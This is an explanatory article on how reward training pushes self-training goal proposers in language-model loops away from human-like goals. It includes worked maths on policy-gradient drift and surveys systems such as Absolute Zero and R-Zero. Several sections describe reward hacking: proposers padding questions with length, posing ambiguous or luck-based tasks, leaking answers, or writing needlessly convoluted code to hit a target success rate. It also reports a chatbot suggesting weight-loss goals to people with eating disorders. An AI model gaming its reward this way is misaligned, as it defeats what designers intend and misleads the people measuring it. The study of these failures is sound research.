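# How reward training pulls self-training goal proposers away from their pretrained sense of human goals

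## What a goal proposer is and where its human-like goals come from

A goal proposer is a language model that invents tasks for a learning agent. In ordinary machine learning, people choose the tasks, for example by writing maths problems or the scoring rules of a game. A goal proposer instead writes a goal in words or code, a solver (a second model, or the same one in another role) tries to achieve it, and the result feeds back into training. This is useful because people write good tasks slowly, and a learner needs harder ones as it improves.

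An off-the-shelf language model tends to propose goals that a person might set, because it learned to write from human text. Many recent systems also train the proposer, rewarding it for goals that are hard, learnable or new. Those rewards usually include no term for whether anyone would want the goal. It is not yet known whether the goals stay human-like after that training, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code.

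### An agent that sets its own goals

Researchers call an agent autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") if it sets its own goals and learns to reach them using its own learning signals. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) judged that an extreme version, which decides everything alone with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. So researchers have long wanted a source of goals that people care about. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a "social peer", a program that reviews what the agent did and reports only the achievements on its list of relevant ones. Their peer was a simple rule that picked out objects in a text game, but they noted that a large language model could replace this rule.

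Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. Their agent, LMA3, acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with objects such as a fridge, a knife and potatoes. The agent gets 25 moves per episode and no list of goals. ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model of March 2023) does three jobs for it, each through a separate prompt.

As relabeler, ChatGPT reads the transcript of an episode and lists up to ten goals the agent happened to achieve, whatever it was attempting at the time. An agent that opened the fridge by accident now has "open the fridge" on its list of goals. As reward function, ChatGPT reads the transcript again and judges which goals the agent actually reached, including those the relabeler just listed. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises goals from this growing list. After that, ChatGPT also acts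 as goal generator. It is given the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then writes a bigger goal and breaks it into two to four known ones. One example was to assemble a meal of fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair, which was broken into frying the potato, cooking the apple and putting both on the chair.

The agent learns crudely, by storing the shortest action sequence that achieved each goal and chaining these sequences together. Even so, LMA3 collected around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes and learned to reach a large fraction of 69 test goals that the researchers had written by hand and never shown it. On 100 transcripts labelled by humans, the reward function missed 9% of true successes and accepted 9% of failures. The generator's complex goals also varied little, and nearly all were some kind of recipe. Colas and colleagues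 attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen. LMA3 prompts its goal proposer, ChatGPT, without changing the model's weights.

### One round of a trained loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a loop that does train the proposer. One model plays both roles, and the tasks are small Python puzzles. In the simplest type, the solver sees a program and an input and has to predict the output. A round goes like this:

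1. The model, as proposer, sees a few of its own past tasks and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The task counts as valid if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of risky packages, and gives the same output on two separate runs. That output becomes the answer key.
3. The model, as solver, attempts the task several times. The share of attempts that succeed is the success rate, p. With two correct answers out of eight, p would be 0.25.
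4. Each solver answer earns a reward for being right. The proposed task earns a reward that depends on p, and earns none if the solver always or never succeeds.
5. Training adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

The validity check in step 2 establishes only that the task runs and has a definite answer, so a pointless program passes as easily as a useful one.

The idea is older than language models. In robotics, "asymmetric self-play" rewarded one agent for setting tasks that another agent failed, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applied the same arrangement to text. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts two separate models from one base model and trains each on its own reward, using a majority vote among the solver's answers in place of an answer key. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop to agents that answer questions by searching. As the solver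 improves, simple questions earn the proposer less reward, so it has to propose more complex ones to earn the same amount. The training target therefore keeps shifting, and the proposer may not settle near where it began.

Few of these loops go beyond tasks with checkable answers. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its proposer writes an open-ended query and a hint, and gets more reward the further the hint shifts the answering model from its unaided reply. The loop uses neither a verifier nor a judge of quality.

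### The pretrained prior

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For a goal g made of tokens g₁, g₂, g₃ and a prompt c:

π(g | c) = π(g₁ | c) × π(g₂ | c, g₁) × π(g₃ | c, g₁, g₂)

A proposer is therefore a probability distribution over all the goals that language can express. The pretrained prior is that distribution before the proposer gets any reward training. To use invented figures, a model prompted with a kitchen might give "tidy up the counter" a probability of one in a thousand and "move the knife between two drawers eleven times" a probability of one in a billion, which is very small but not zero.

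The prior depends on the prompt as well as the weights. When Colas and colleagues kept the same ChatGPT model but replaced eleven plain example goals in the relabeler's prompt with eleven more elaborate ones, the agent's goals became more varied and more abstract.

"Pretrained" is used loosely here, because some of these models had further training after raw text prediction. ChatGPT had been trained a good deal more, to follow instructions and give answers that human raters liked. Zhao and colleagues started from a general base model and a related model specialised in code. The theorem-proving experiments in *CompassPlay* (2026) started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which already specialised in formal proofs. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, first gave their proposer a short round of supervised training because the base model had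 trouble keeping to the required format. The prior therefore reflects both human text and whatever the developers taught afterwards, and a theorem prover's prior probably has little to do with everyday human goals.

### Three senses of "human-like"

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for trusting the prior. It starts from the problem that a learning agent can always find tasks that are learnable but boring, such as endlessly rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Formulas for "interesting" tend to fail because an optimiser finds ways to satisfy them without producing anything interesting. But people often write about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on that writing should have learned the distinction.

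They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were far too hard, and had GPT-3 flag the boring tasks so that the agent would rarely practise them. This agent learned more than agents that sampled tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the boring tasks were numerical repeats of the interesting ones ("collect 7 wood"), so GPT-3 could spot them without a general sense of what people find worthwhile.

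A goal can be "human-like" in at least three senses, and it can fit one without fitting the others. It can be worded as a person would word it, it can interest people, meaning someone would want to do it or see it done, and it can be acceptable, meaning people would not object to an agent pursuing it. "Collect 7 wood" is naturally worded but of little interest. LMA3 generated "waste food", which is also naturally worded but is a poor goal to teach a kitchen robot. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended the wellness chatbot Tessa after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Those goals were fluently worded, and many people set them, but they were unacceptable for those users. Human text records bad goals along with good ones, so there is no reason to expect a model of that text to favour acceptable goals by default. Later training in instruction-following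 may do more for acceptability than text prediction did.

Even on interest, the model's prior differs noticeably from the human distribution before any reward training. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of living-room objects and asked for tasks to pass the time. Relaxing and household activities made up 32% of people's proposals but only 5% of GPT-4o's, even when its prompt included a real participant's values and thinking style. GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic 74% of the time, and they involved another person much less often than people's did. Yet human raters who did not know which tasks came from the model found its tasks more fun and more novel.

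In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied choosing goals, whereas Lu and colleagues had studied inventing them. They let 175 people and five models pick freely among six potions to learn to brew. People spread their choices and worked through the potions in cycles. Most of the models kept returning to a potion they had already solved, and separate runs of one model resembled each other far more than people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour but still spread its choices less widely. Six potions is a small set of goals, and newer models may behave differently, although a check with GPT-5.4 playing the original on-screen version gave similar overall results. The resemblance to people that reward training can erode was therefore partial to begin with.

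### How a reward changes the probabilities

Nearly all the loops above use some form of policy-gradient update. In Huang and colleagues' *G-Zero*, the proposer writes a group of goals from the same prompt, and the reward function scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average goals slightly more probable and the tokens of below-average goals slightly less probable. It also limits how much any single update can gain from changing a probability.

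Say four goals score 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.375, and the adjusted scores are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The first goal gains the most probability and the last loses the most. Because each goal is compared only with the others in its group, the best-scoring one becomes more likely even if all four are contrived, meaning they score well but no person would have reason to set them.

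Researchers usually measure how far such updates have moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Suppose a proposer can produce only two goals, and starts with 0.9 on "tidy up the counter" and 0.1 on the business with the knife and the drawers. After some training each has probability 0.5. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is

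0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

An unchanged model would score zero. If training raised the knife goal's probability to 0.99, the score would be about 2.22. The measure is asymmetric. In the 50–50 case, computing the old distribution's divergence from the new one gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. The measure also doesn't depend on what the goals mean. A proposer that put all its probability on tidying the counter would score only 0.11, even though it had lost every other goal.

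Some systems use a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) includes one partly to stop the proposer from producing meaningless adversarial strings. *G-Zero* does not use one.

### Prompted proposers and trained proposers

LMA3's proposer can also drift, in a sense, because its prompt lists goals the agent has already reached, and odd goals in that list can lead to odder ones. But its weights don't change, so a fresh prompt restores the original behaviour. If training changes a proposer's weights and makes ordinary goals extremely unlikely, a better prompt may not bring them back, and the old distribution survives only if someone kept a copy of the old weights.

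Proposers are trained because it helps the solver. The *R-Zero* project page compares an untrained challenger (its name for the proposer) with a trained one. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the solver's average score across the reported benchmarks rose from 34.5 to 36.4 on questions from the untrained challenger, and to 38.7 after three rounds with the trained one. With the smaller 4B model, the score rose from 27.1 to 30.8 with the untrained challenger and to 34.6 with the trained one. In both cases, the gain with the untrained challenger was a little under half the gain with the trained one. These scores measure the solver, so they don't show what either challenger's questions looked like to a person.

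A proposer can change during training even when it isn't rewarded. *CompassPlay* includes comparison runs that reward only the solver. In the theorem-proving runs, the proposer is a separate model, and its weights stay fixed. In the coding runs, the proposer and solver share weights, so every update to the solver also changes what the proposer writes.

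## How repeated reward updates reshape the distribution of goals

A single reward update changes a goal's probability only slightly. But training repeats the update hundreds or thousands of times, each time starting from the probabilities the last update produced, so small differences in reward compound. The result is easiest to see with a proposer that is just a table of goals and their probabilities.

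### The reweighting formula

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) works out what happens to such a table under natural policy gradient, a version of the policy-gradient update that measures a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the weights do. Each update multiplies a goal's probability by an exponential factor, then rescales the table so that it sums to 1:

new probability of g = old probability of g × exp(η × A(g)) / Z

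Here η is the step size, Z is the rescaling constant and A(g) is the goal's advantage, meaning its reward minus the table's current average reward. Subtracting the average shrinks or grows every row by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, so the plain reward r(g) can stand in for A(g). If the rewards stay fixed, the exponentials multiply and the step sizes add up. Writing λ for the total step size so far, p₀ for the pretrained prior and ∝ for "is proportional to":

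p(g) ∝ p₀(g) × exp(λ × r(g))

The prior enters once, as a starting weight, while λ grows for as long as training goes on. Comparing two goals a and b makes this plainer:

ln[p(a) / p(b)] = ln[p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + λ × [r(a) − r(b)]

The more natural goal starts out more probable under the prior, but a goal with a higher reward closes the gap in log probability at a constant rate as λ grows. In the previous section's invented example, tidying the counter was a million times more probable than moving a knife between two drawers eleven times. If the knife goal earns 0.2 more reward, the two become equally probable at λ ≈ 69. Making the knife goal another thousand times less probable at the start delays this only to λ ≈ 104.

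### A worked example

Suppose a proposer chooses among three kinds of goal. Ordinary goals make up 90% of the prior, hard but sensible goals 9.9%, and contrived goals 0.1%. The proposer earns a learnability reward of 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the solver's success rate. The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds. All the figures are invented.

| | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived | Average reward |
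|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| Share at λ = 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.26 |
| Share at λ = 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.30 |
| Share at λ = 10 | 2% | 91% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Share at λ = 23 | under 0.001% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Share at λ = 100 | almost 0 | under 0.001% | over 99.999% | 1.00 |

At λ = 10, for instance, the weights are 0.90 × e² ≈ 6.65 for the ordinary goals, 0.099 × e⁸ ≈ 295 for the hard ones and 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22 for the contrived ones. Dividing each weight by the total of about 324 gives the shares in the table.

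The designers want most of the change up to λ = 10, because a solver learns little from goals it already reaches nine times out of ten. In this example, λ = 10 is also about the best moment to stop, because the hard goals gain share only while their reward of 0.8 is above the average, and the average passes 0.8 just before λ = 10. After that, the hard goals lose share to the contrived ones.

The reward does not show when the turning point is reached. It depends only on the success rate, so a contrived goal at 0.5 earns more reward than a sensible one at 0.6 for the same reason that the sensible one earns more than an ordinary one at 0.9. The average reward rises throughout, and someone watching that curve would see steady improvement. λ also can't be read off a real run, so the table gives the order of events but not the number of training steps they take.

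Better exploration or a better reward wouldn't change the endpoint. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. (With a KL penalty of strength β, the best solution has the same form as the formula above, but λ stops at 1/β.)

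### When sensible goals also earn the top reward

The example assumes that only contrived goals earn the full reward, but in practice there are probably plenty of sensible goals that a solver reaches about half the time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash* that this kind of reweighting multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with equal reward by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

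If a tenth of the hard but sensible goals had a success rate of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the share of contrived goals would level off at around 9% instead of approaching 100%. So in the idealised table, contrived goals take over only if they earn more reward than the best sensible ones.

Some experiments support the idea that ties in reward favour the prior. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas supervised training on the same prompts made it lose much more of its earlier ability. In a toy task, they also trained a small network to label handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Reward training changed the network less than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen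 correct labels did. They conclude that, among equally good solutions, reward training tends to find ones close to the original model.

That result is reassuring for a proposer only to the extent that its highest-reward goals include sensible ones. A right-or-wrong reward creates a huge number of ties, since every correct answer gets the same reward. A graded reward for difficulty creates fewer ties, and if the highest-reward goals are contrived, the closest solution that maximises the reward is still contrived.

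Ties are also less stable under the plain policy gradient than under the natural one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the balance between two outcomes i and j changes over time in that case:

rate of change of ln[pᵢ / pⱼ] = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

The update to each outcome is multiplied by that outcome's current probability, so a common outcome gains on a rare one even when both earn the same reward. In a test on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, GRPO, the group-scored update described in the previous section, found both endpoints early in training but ended up at the one with 35 paths nearly every time.

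For a proposer, this slows erosion but also reduces variety. At the start of the worked example, the push is 0.099 × 0.54 ≈ 0.053 on the hard goals and 0.001 × 0.74 ≈ 0.0007 on the contrived goals. At first, then, the hard goals become even more likely relative to the contrived ones, although they receive less reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that exact plain gradient ascent still reaches the highest-reward option eventually, and conjectures that it can be exponentially slow in, for example, the number of states. A real run might well stop long before that, but in the meantime rare sensible goals, like the contrived ones, would become less likely relative to the hard goals.

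### Rare goals and similar goals

The table also assumes that every goal gets its exact update, but a real proposer learns only from the goals it writes. As Wu and colleagues note, an outcome with probability s turns up at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With eight proposals in a group, the contrived goals in the example would appear in fewer than 1% of groups at first. A single goal with a prior of one in a billion would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million proposals. Many contrived goals may therefore never get the first reward needed for their probability to start compounding.

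Later in training, the same limit works against the ordinary goals. No finite update lowers a probability to exactly zero, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes for the natural policy gradient. But by λ = 100 the ordinary goals' share is around 10⁻³², too small for any run to sample one again. If the reward then changed in their favour, it would have no samples to act on.

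Wu and colleagues measured similar losses in solvers. They gave models thousands of attempts at each problem in a large set, both before and after reward training. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 problems it had never solved before, but it failed every attempt at 175 that it had previously solved at least once. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, training raised a closely related model's success rate with one attempt per puzzle from 4% to 28%, but lowered the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%. Because these models were answering fixed questions rather than proposing goals, the results show only that reward training can make a model's rarer outputs less likely.

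A language model uses the same weights for every goal, so an update on one goal also changes the probabilities of others. In a simple model that scores goals from a list of features, the exponent in the update becomes the best fit to the advantage that those features allow. Two goals with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same boost, even if only one of them had a high advantage. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a similar result for language models, in which an update on one sample changes the probabilities of other outputs in proportion to a similarity determined by the model's weights.

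That similarity is often high. Tomihari compared the internal representations of different samples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. The analysis suggests that when representations are this similar, part of each update reinforces whatever the model sampled, regardless of context. This would make the model more confident and its outputs less varied.

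Rewarding one goal also makes similar goals more likely, which partly undoes the protection a proposer gets from rarely writing strange goals. Rewarding the knife-and-drawers goal would probably also raise the probability of moving a fork between two shelves nine times, a goal the proposer may never have written. Sensible hard goals should spread in the same way, and we can't tell from the theory which kind would spread faster.

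### A solver that keeps improving

The formula also assumed fixed rewards, whereas a real proposer's rewards shift as the solver improves. The exponent then becomes a running total of what the goal has earned:

p(g) ∝ p₀(g) × exp(η₁r₁(g) + η₂r₂(g) + …)

When the solver's success rate on the hard goals rises from 0.6 to 0.9, their reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Contrived goals also lose their reward once the solver masters them. In the long run, the proposer therefore favours whichever family keeps supplying goals the solver hasn't mastered. Contrived goals may have an advantage here, since the proposer can easily turn eleven moves into twelve or add a third drawer. Goals that depend on luck are a worse problem because the solver can never master them. If the goal is to guess which of two drawers holds the knife, the success rate stays at 0.5 however much the solver learns, and the goal earns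 the full reward indefinitely.

A falling reward doesn't restore the old distribution, either. Suppose at λ = 10 the solver becomes equally good at all three kinds of goal and each earns 0.2. Further updates would leave the shares at 2%, 91% and 7%. The ordinary goals would recover only if they earned more than the others, and a goal that the solver already reaches nine times out of ten is more likely to become one it always reaches, which earns nothing.

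### Whether training sets any limit on drift

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a general result about how far reward training can move a model away from human language. They study the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which in recent models is sometimes hard for people to read. They measure drift by the KL divergence weighted by human probabilities, whereas the example in the previous section used the trained model's probabilities. Drift is therefore large when the model almost never writes something that people would write.

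Their proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Vocabulary and text length are finite, and people and models alike give every possible text some probability above zero.
- The questions and correct answers come from a fixed distribution.
- The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing for the reasoning.
- A reward-training run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls.

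Under these assumptions, reward training sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that answers each question by writing the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, then giving the answer most likely to be correct. In the constructed training run, this model makes up half of a mixture with the starting model, then two thirds, then three quarters, and so on. The average reward never falls, because the hypothetical model gives the best possible answers. But the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit.

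Supervised training on fixed data limits how far a model can drift from human language. The model's average error on the data never rises above its starting value, so the model stays within a fixed distance of the data, which are a fixed distance from human language. The limit could still be high, and Sullivan and Koller note that a given supervised run may drift further than a given reward-trained one.

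They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reachable reward, since loosening the cap always allows a little more. They don't establish how much a given cap lowers it, and in practice the reduction could be very small.

The theorem about reward training proves that a run with unlimited drift exists, but not that gradient updates would produce it. Sullivan and Koller say that reward training permits drift but does not by itself cause it. Their definition also counts lost variety as drift. The same proof would work if the imagined model always wrote the *most* human reasoning, because it would still lose everything else that people write. By this measure, a proposer whose only goal was to tidy the counter would have drifted infinitely far without proposing anything contrived.

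Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that drift depends on the task. They trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, five times with each method, and had other models guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, with the question hidden. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift comes from learning new behaviour, but three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

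The theorem's assumptions only partly fit a goal proposer. The assumptions of finite text and non-zero probabilities pose no problem, and the reward needn't be 0 or 1. If the solver stays fixed, the same blending argument works for any reward on goals, by shifting probability towards the least human-like of the highest-reward goals. The unrewarded part of a goal is anything that doesn't affect its success rate, such as whether anyone would want it done, and this can drift just as the reasoning text can. However, the assumption of a fixed distribution of questions and answers fails. When the solver changes, a proposer's average reward can fall during an ordinary run, and the theorem doesn't cover such a run.

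The limit on supervised training applies more directly, but only to a proposer that trains on a fixed collection of goals. The proof doesn't cover a loop that fine-tunes its proposer on goals from earlier rounds, because that loop keeps changing its own training data.

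## Rewards for learnability and difficulty

The learnability reward in the previous section's worked example comes from R-Zero, and several other systems use similar rewards. Apart from penalties for repetition and bad formatting, all of these rewards depend only on p, the solver's success rate on the goal.

### The formulas side by side

Absolute Zero gives a proposed task a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. R-Zero uses 1 − 2|p − 1/2| and subtracts a penalty for repetition. Another common choice is p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is largest when success is hardest to predict. Yu and colleagues describe SPICE, which writes questions from a collection of documents and uses a bell-shaped reward centred on a variance of 0.25, the highest value p(1 − p) can take. *Self-Questioning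 Language Models* has the simplest rule, which gives 1 if the solver succeeds on some attempts but not all, and 0 otherwise.

| Success rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero, before the repetition penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

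R-Zero's formula and p(1 − p) rank goals in the same order, and the difference in scale mostly disappears when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues call Absolute Zero's formula a learnability reward, but for p strictly between 0 and 1, it rises with difficulty. It gives a task at p = 0.1 nine times the reward of one at p = 0.9, whereas R-Zero rewards both equally.

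In practice the difference is smaller, because nobody knows p exactly. Zhao and colleagues estimate it from eight attempts. A task with a true success rate of p shows no successes in eight attempts with probability (1 − p)⁸, and then it earns nothing. Its average reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which peaks at p ≈ 0.26. A task at p = 0.1 earns about 0.47 on average, slightly less than the 0.50 for a task at p = 0.5. So the noise in the estimate protects the proposer somewhat from chasing nearly impossible tasks.

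In R-Zero, which has no answer key, p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which reuses the reward, states this definition explicitly. Because p measures agreement, it can be high even when the most common answer is wrong. It also can't reach zero. If eight attempts at a nonsensical question produce eight different answers, p is 1/8 and the question still receives a reward of 0.25 before the repetition penalty. *Self-Questioning Language Models* gives no reward in that case.

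Questions in a batch are clustered by overlapping wording, and each question's repetition penalty is its cluster's share of the batch. If 50 of the 500 questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each has 0.1 subtracted from its reward.

### From Alice and Bob to language models

These rewards descend from an experiment with agents that had no pretrained sense of human goals to lose. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice moves around a small simulated world, perhaps flipping a light switch or opening a door, and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

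Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)
Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. Alice earns more when Bob is slow, but pays for her own time. If Bob runs out of time, the rules set t_B to the episode's step limit minus t_A, so Alice's reward becomes γ times the limit minus 2t_A. With a limit of 80 steps and γ = 1, defeating Bob with a 5-step task earns Alice 70, while defeating him with a 30-step task earns her only 20. Her best strategy is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob can't yet do.

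In a corridor of 25 positions, Alice began with easy tasks and moved on to longer ones as Bob improved. An Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but held him back later, because he never trained on long trips.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, in a finite world without randomness, Bob will be able to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps once neither side can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than he could be. And if Bob were slow at any task, Alice could earn something by setting it. This is a good result for an agent learning how its world works, but it covers every transition equally, including those nobody would want, and nothing in the argument implies that practice will favour useful tasks.

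The language-model versions drop two of the original safeguards. Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, which guarantees that it's possible, and each step she takes lowers her reward, which keeps tasks short. A language model only has to describe a task, and the formulas above don't penalize length. But these models start with a prior learned from human text, which Alice lacked.

### Ways to reach a middling success rate

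A proposer can reach the success rate that earns the most reward without finding a worthwhile goal, and the easiest way is to make tasks longer. If a solver gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time, it completes a chain of 14 steps about half the time and a chain of 45 steps about one time in ten, so the proposer can set the success rate by choosing the number of steps. If the solver improves to 99% per step, the proposer needs 69 steps to bring the success rate back to a half. Longer tasks can therefore keep earning reward long after the proposer has stopped producing new kinds of task.

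Stacking conditions works in a similar way. *Self-Questioning Language Models* prints samples from a proposer that had instructions to write three-digit arithmetic problems. At the start of training it wrote 563 + 247 − 189. After ten steps it wrote 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and after twenty, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which comes to about 235.69. These are single samples, and here the stacking does little harm, because arithmetic practice was the purpose. With household goals, the same habit would produce instructions like "put the red cup left of the blue cup, but only if the fridge is open and the knife is on a chair". (A later section describes a proposer of Lean theorems that went badly wrong.)

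Ambiguous questions earn the most reward when p measures agreement among the solver's answers. For example, the answer to "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" is three if the solver counts only the days in between and four if it subtracts. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the question earns R-Zero's full reward, even though the solver can do the arithmetic perfectly. Training on the majority answer may eventually lead the solver to settle on one reading, but the proposer can then write another ambiguous question.

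Absolute Zero's validity check is partly meant to exclude answers that depend on chance, but a program with two equally likely outputs would still give matching results on both runs half the time. Luck can also come from the solver. For example, a program that multiplies two 40-digit numbers and returns the middle digit of the product gives the same output on every run, but a solver that can't do the multiplication will guess the digit about one time in ten. By the calculation above, that gives the proposer an average reward of 0.47. If the program returned only whether the digit was even, the solver would guess correctly about half the time.

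A proposer can also make an otherwise impossible task solvable by giving away part of the answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some programs contained variables that leaked the answer and comments that explained the code. Removing either lowered performance, so they kept both. They suggest that the comments may act as hints that let the solver learn from tasks it couldn't otherwise do. This helps training, but it also makes p depend partly on how much the proposer reveals.

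### How Absolute Zero's tasks changed

Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures of code complexity during training, along with how much the programs and their answers varied. All of these measures rose, although none was part of the reward. The researchers also compared the proposer's programs with the solver's code for the same functions. The proposer's versions scored 0.27 higher on average for "cognitive complexity", a measure of how hard code is to follow. The researchers conclude that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted.

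One published task shows what this can look like. The proposer presents a problem about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. The program fills a grid in a zigzag and reads it back out. Its comments describe a further transformation, but that transformation leaves every number unchanged. The program uses only the list's length, so any other list of the same length would give the same output. The task is valid and has a definite answer, but it's hard to see why anyone would want to solve it.

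This is only one example, and Zhao and colleagues also report string problems, dynamic programming and a program that uses Heron's formula to find a triangle's area. The reward may not explain all of the convolution. The proposer's prompt calls for code that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning", describes the task as an IQ test, and lists difficulty among the criteria. A solver asked to reproduce a function also doesn't need to complicate it, so the 0.27 gap may come more from the difference between the two jobs than from the training.

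In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues required new programs to build on earlier ones, hoping that difficulty would accumulate. The model often met this requirement by returning the earlier program's output unchanged, which was easier than writing a convoluted program.

### How R-Zero's questions changed

Yu and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of drift under a learnability reward. They reran R-Zero and analysed its questions as training went on, measuring variety by 2-gram diversity, which is based on how many different pairs of neighbouring words appear. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again while the questions got much longer. A longer question contains more word pairs, so the score can rise even if the questions are no more varied in content. Yu and colleagues conclude that the added length explains most of the rise.

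To measure difficulty, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write answer keys for questions from different stages of training, then had the same Qwen3-8B-Base model attempt them all. The share of wrong answers rose over training. This is partly a success by R-Zero's standard, since its challenger is supposed to keep up with an improving solver. But Yu and colleagues attribute most of the increase to length rather than deeper reasoning, and they call it reward hacking, meaning the model raised its score without doing what the designers wanted.

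This fits the arithmetic above, in which longer chains lower p without any new idea. Extra words might also reduce the overlap between questions, and so the repetition penalty. However, Yu and colleagues infer the role of length from curves that rise together. A firmer test would compare long and short questions on the same underlying problem. They were also presenting R-Few, a rival method that adds human examples, with R-Zero as the baseline to beat. But several of them had helped build R-Zero, so they had less reason than most to exaggerate its faults.

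None of this directly measures whether the questions became less human-like, since people also write long questions and a varied set of short ones can still be contrived. But a proposer that narrows its range and then pads its questions is moving away from the prior in at least two ways a reader would notice.

### What happens without a filter on tasks

R-Zero's questions drifted while its solver kept improving, at least for a time. In other runs, the whole loop fails. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the reward or the selection of tasks causes this failure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The main task was to predict what a Python program prints.

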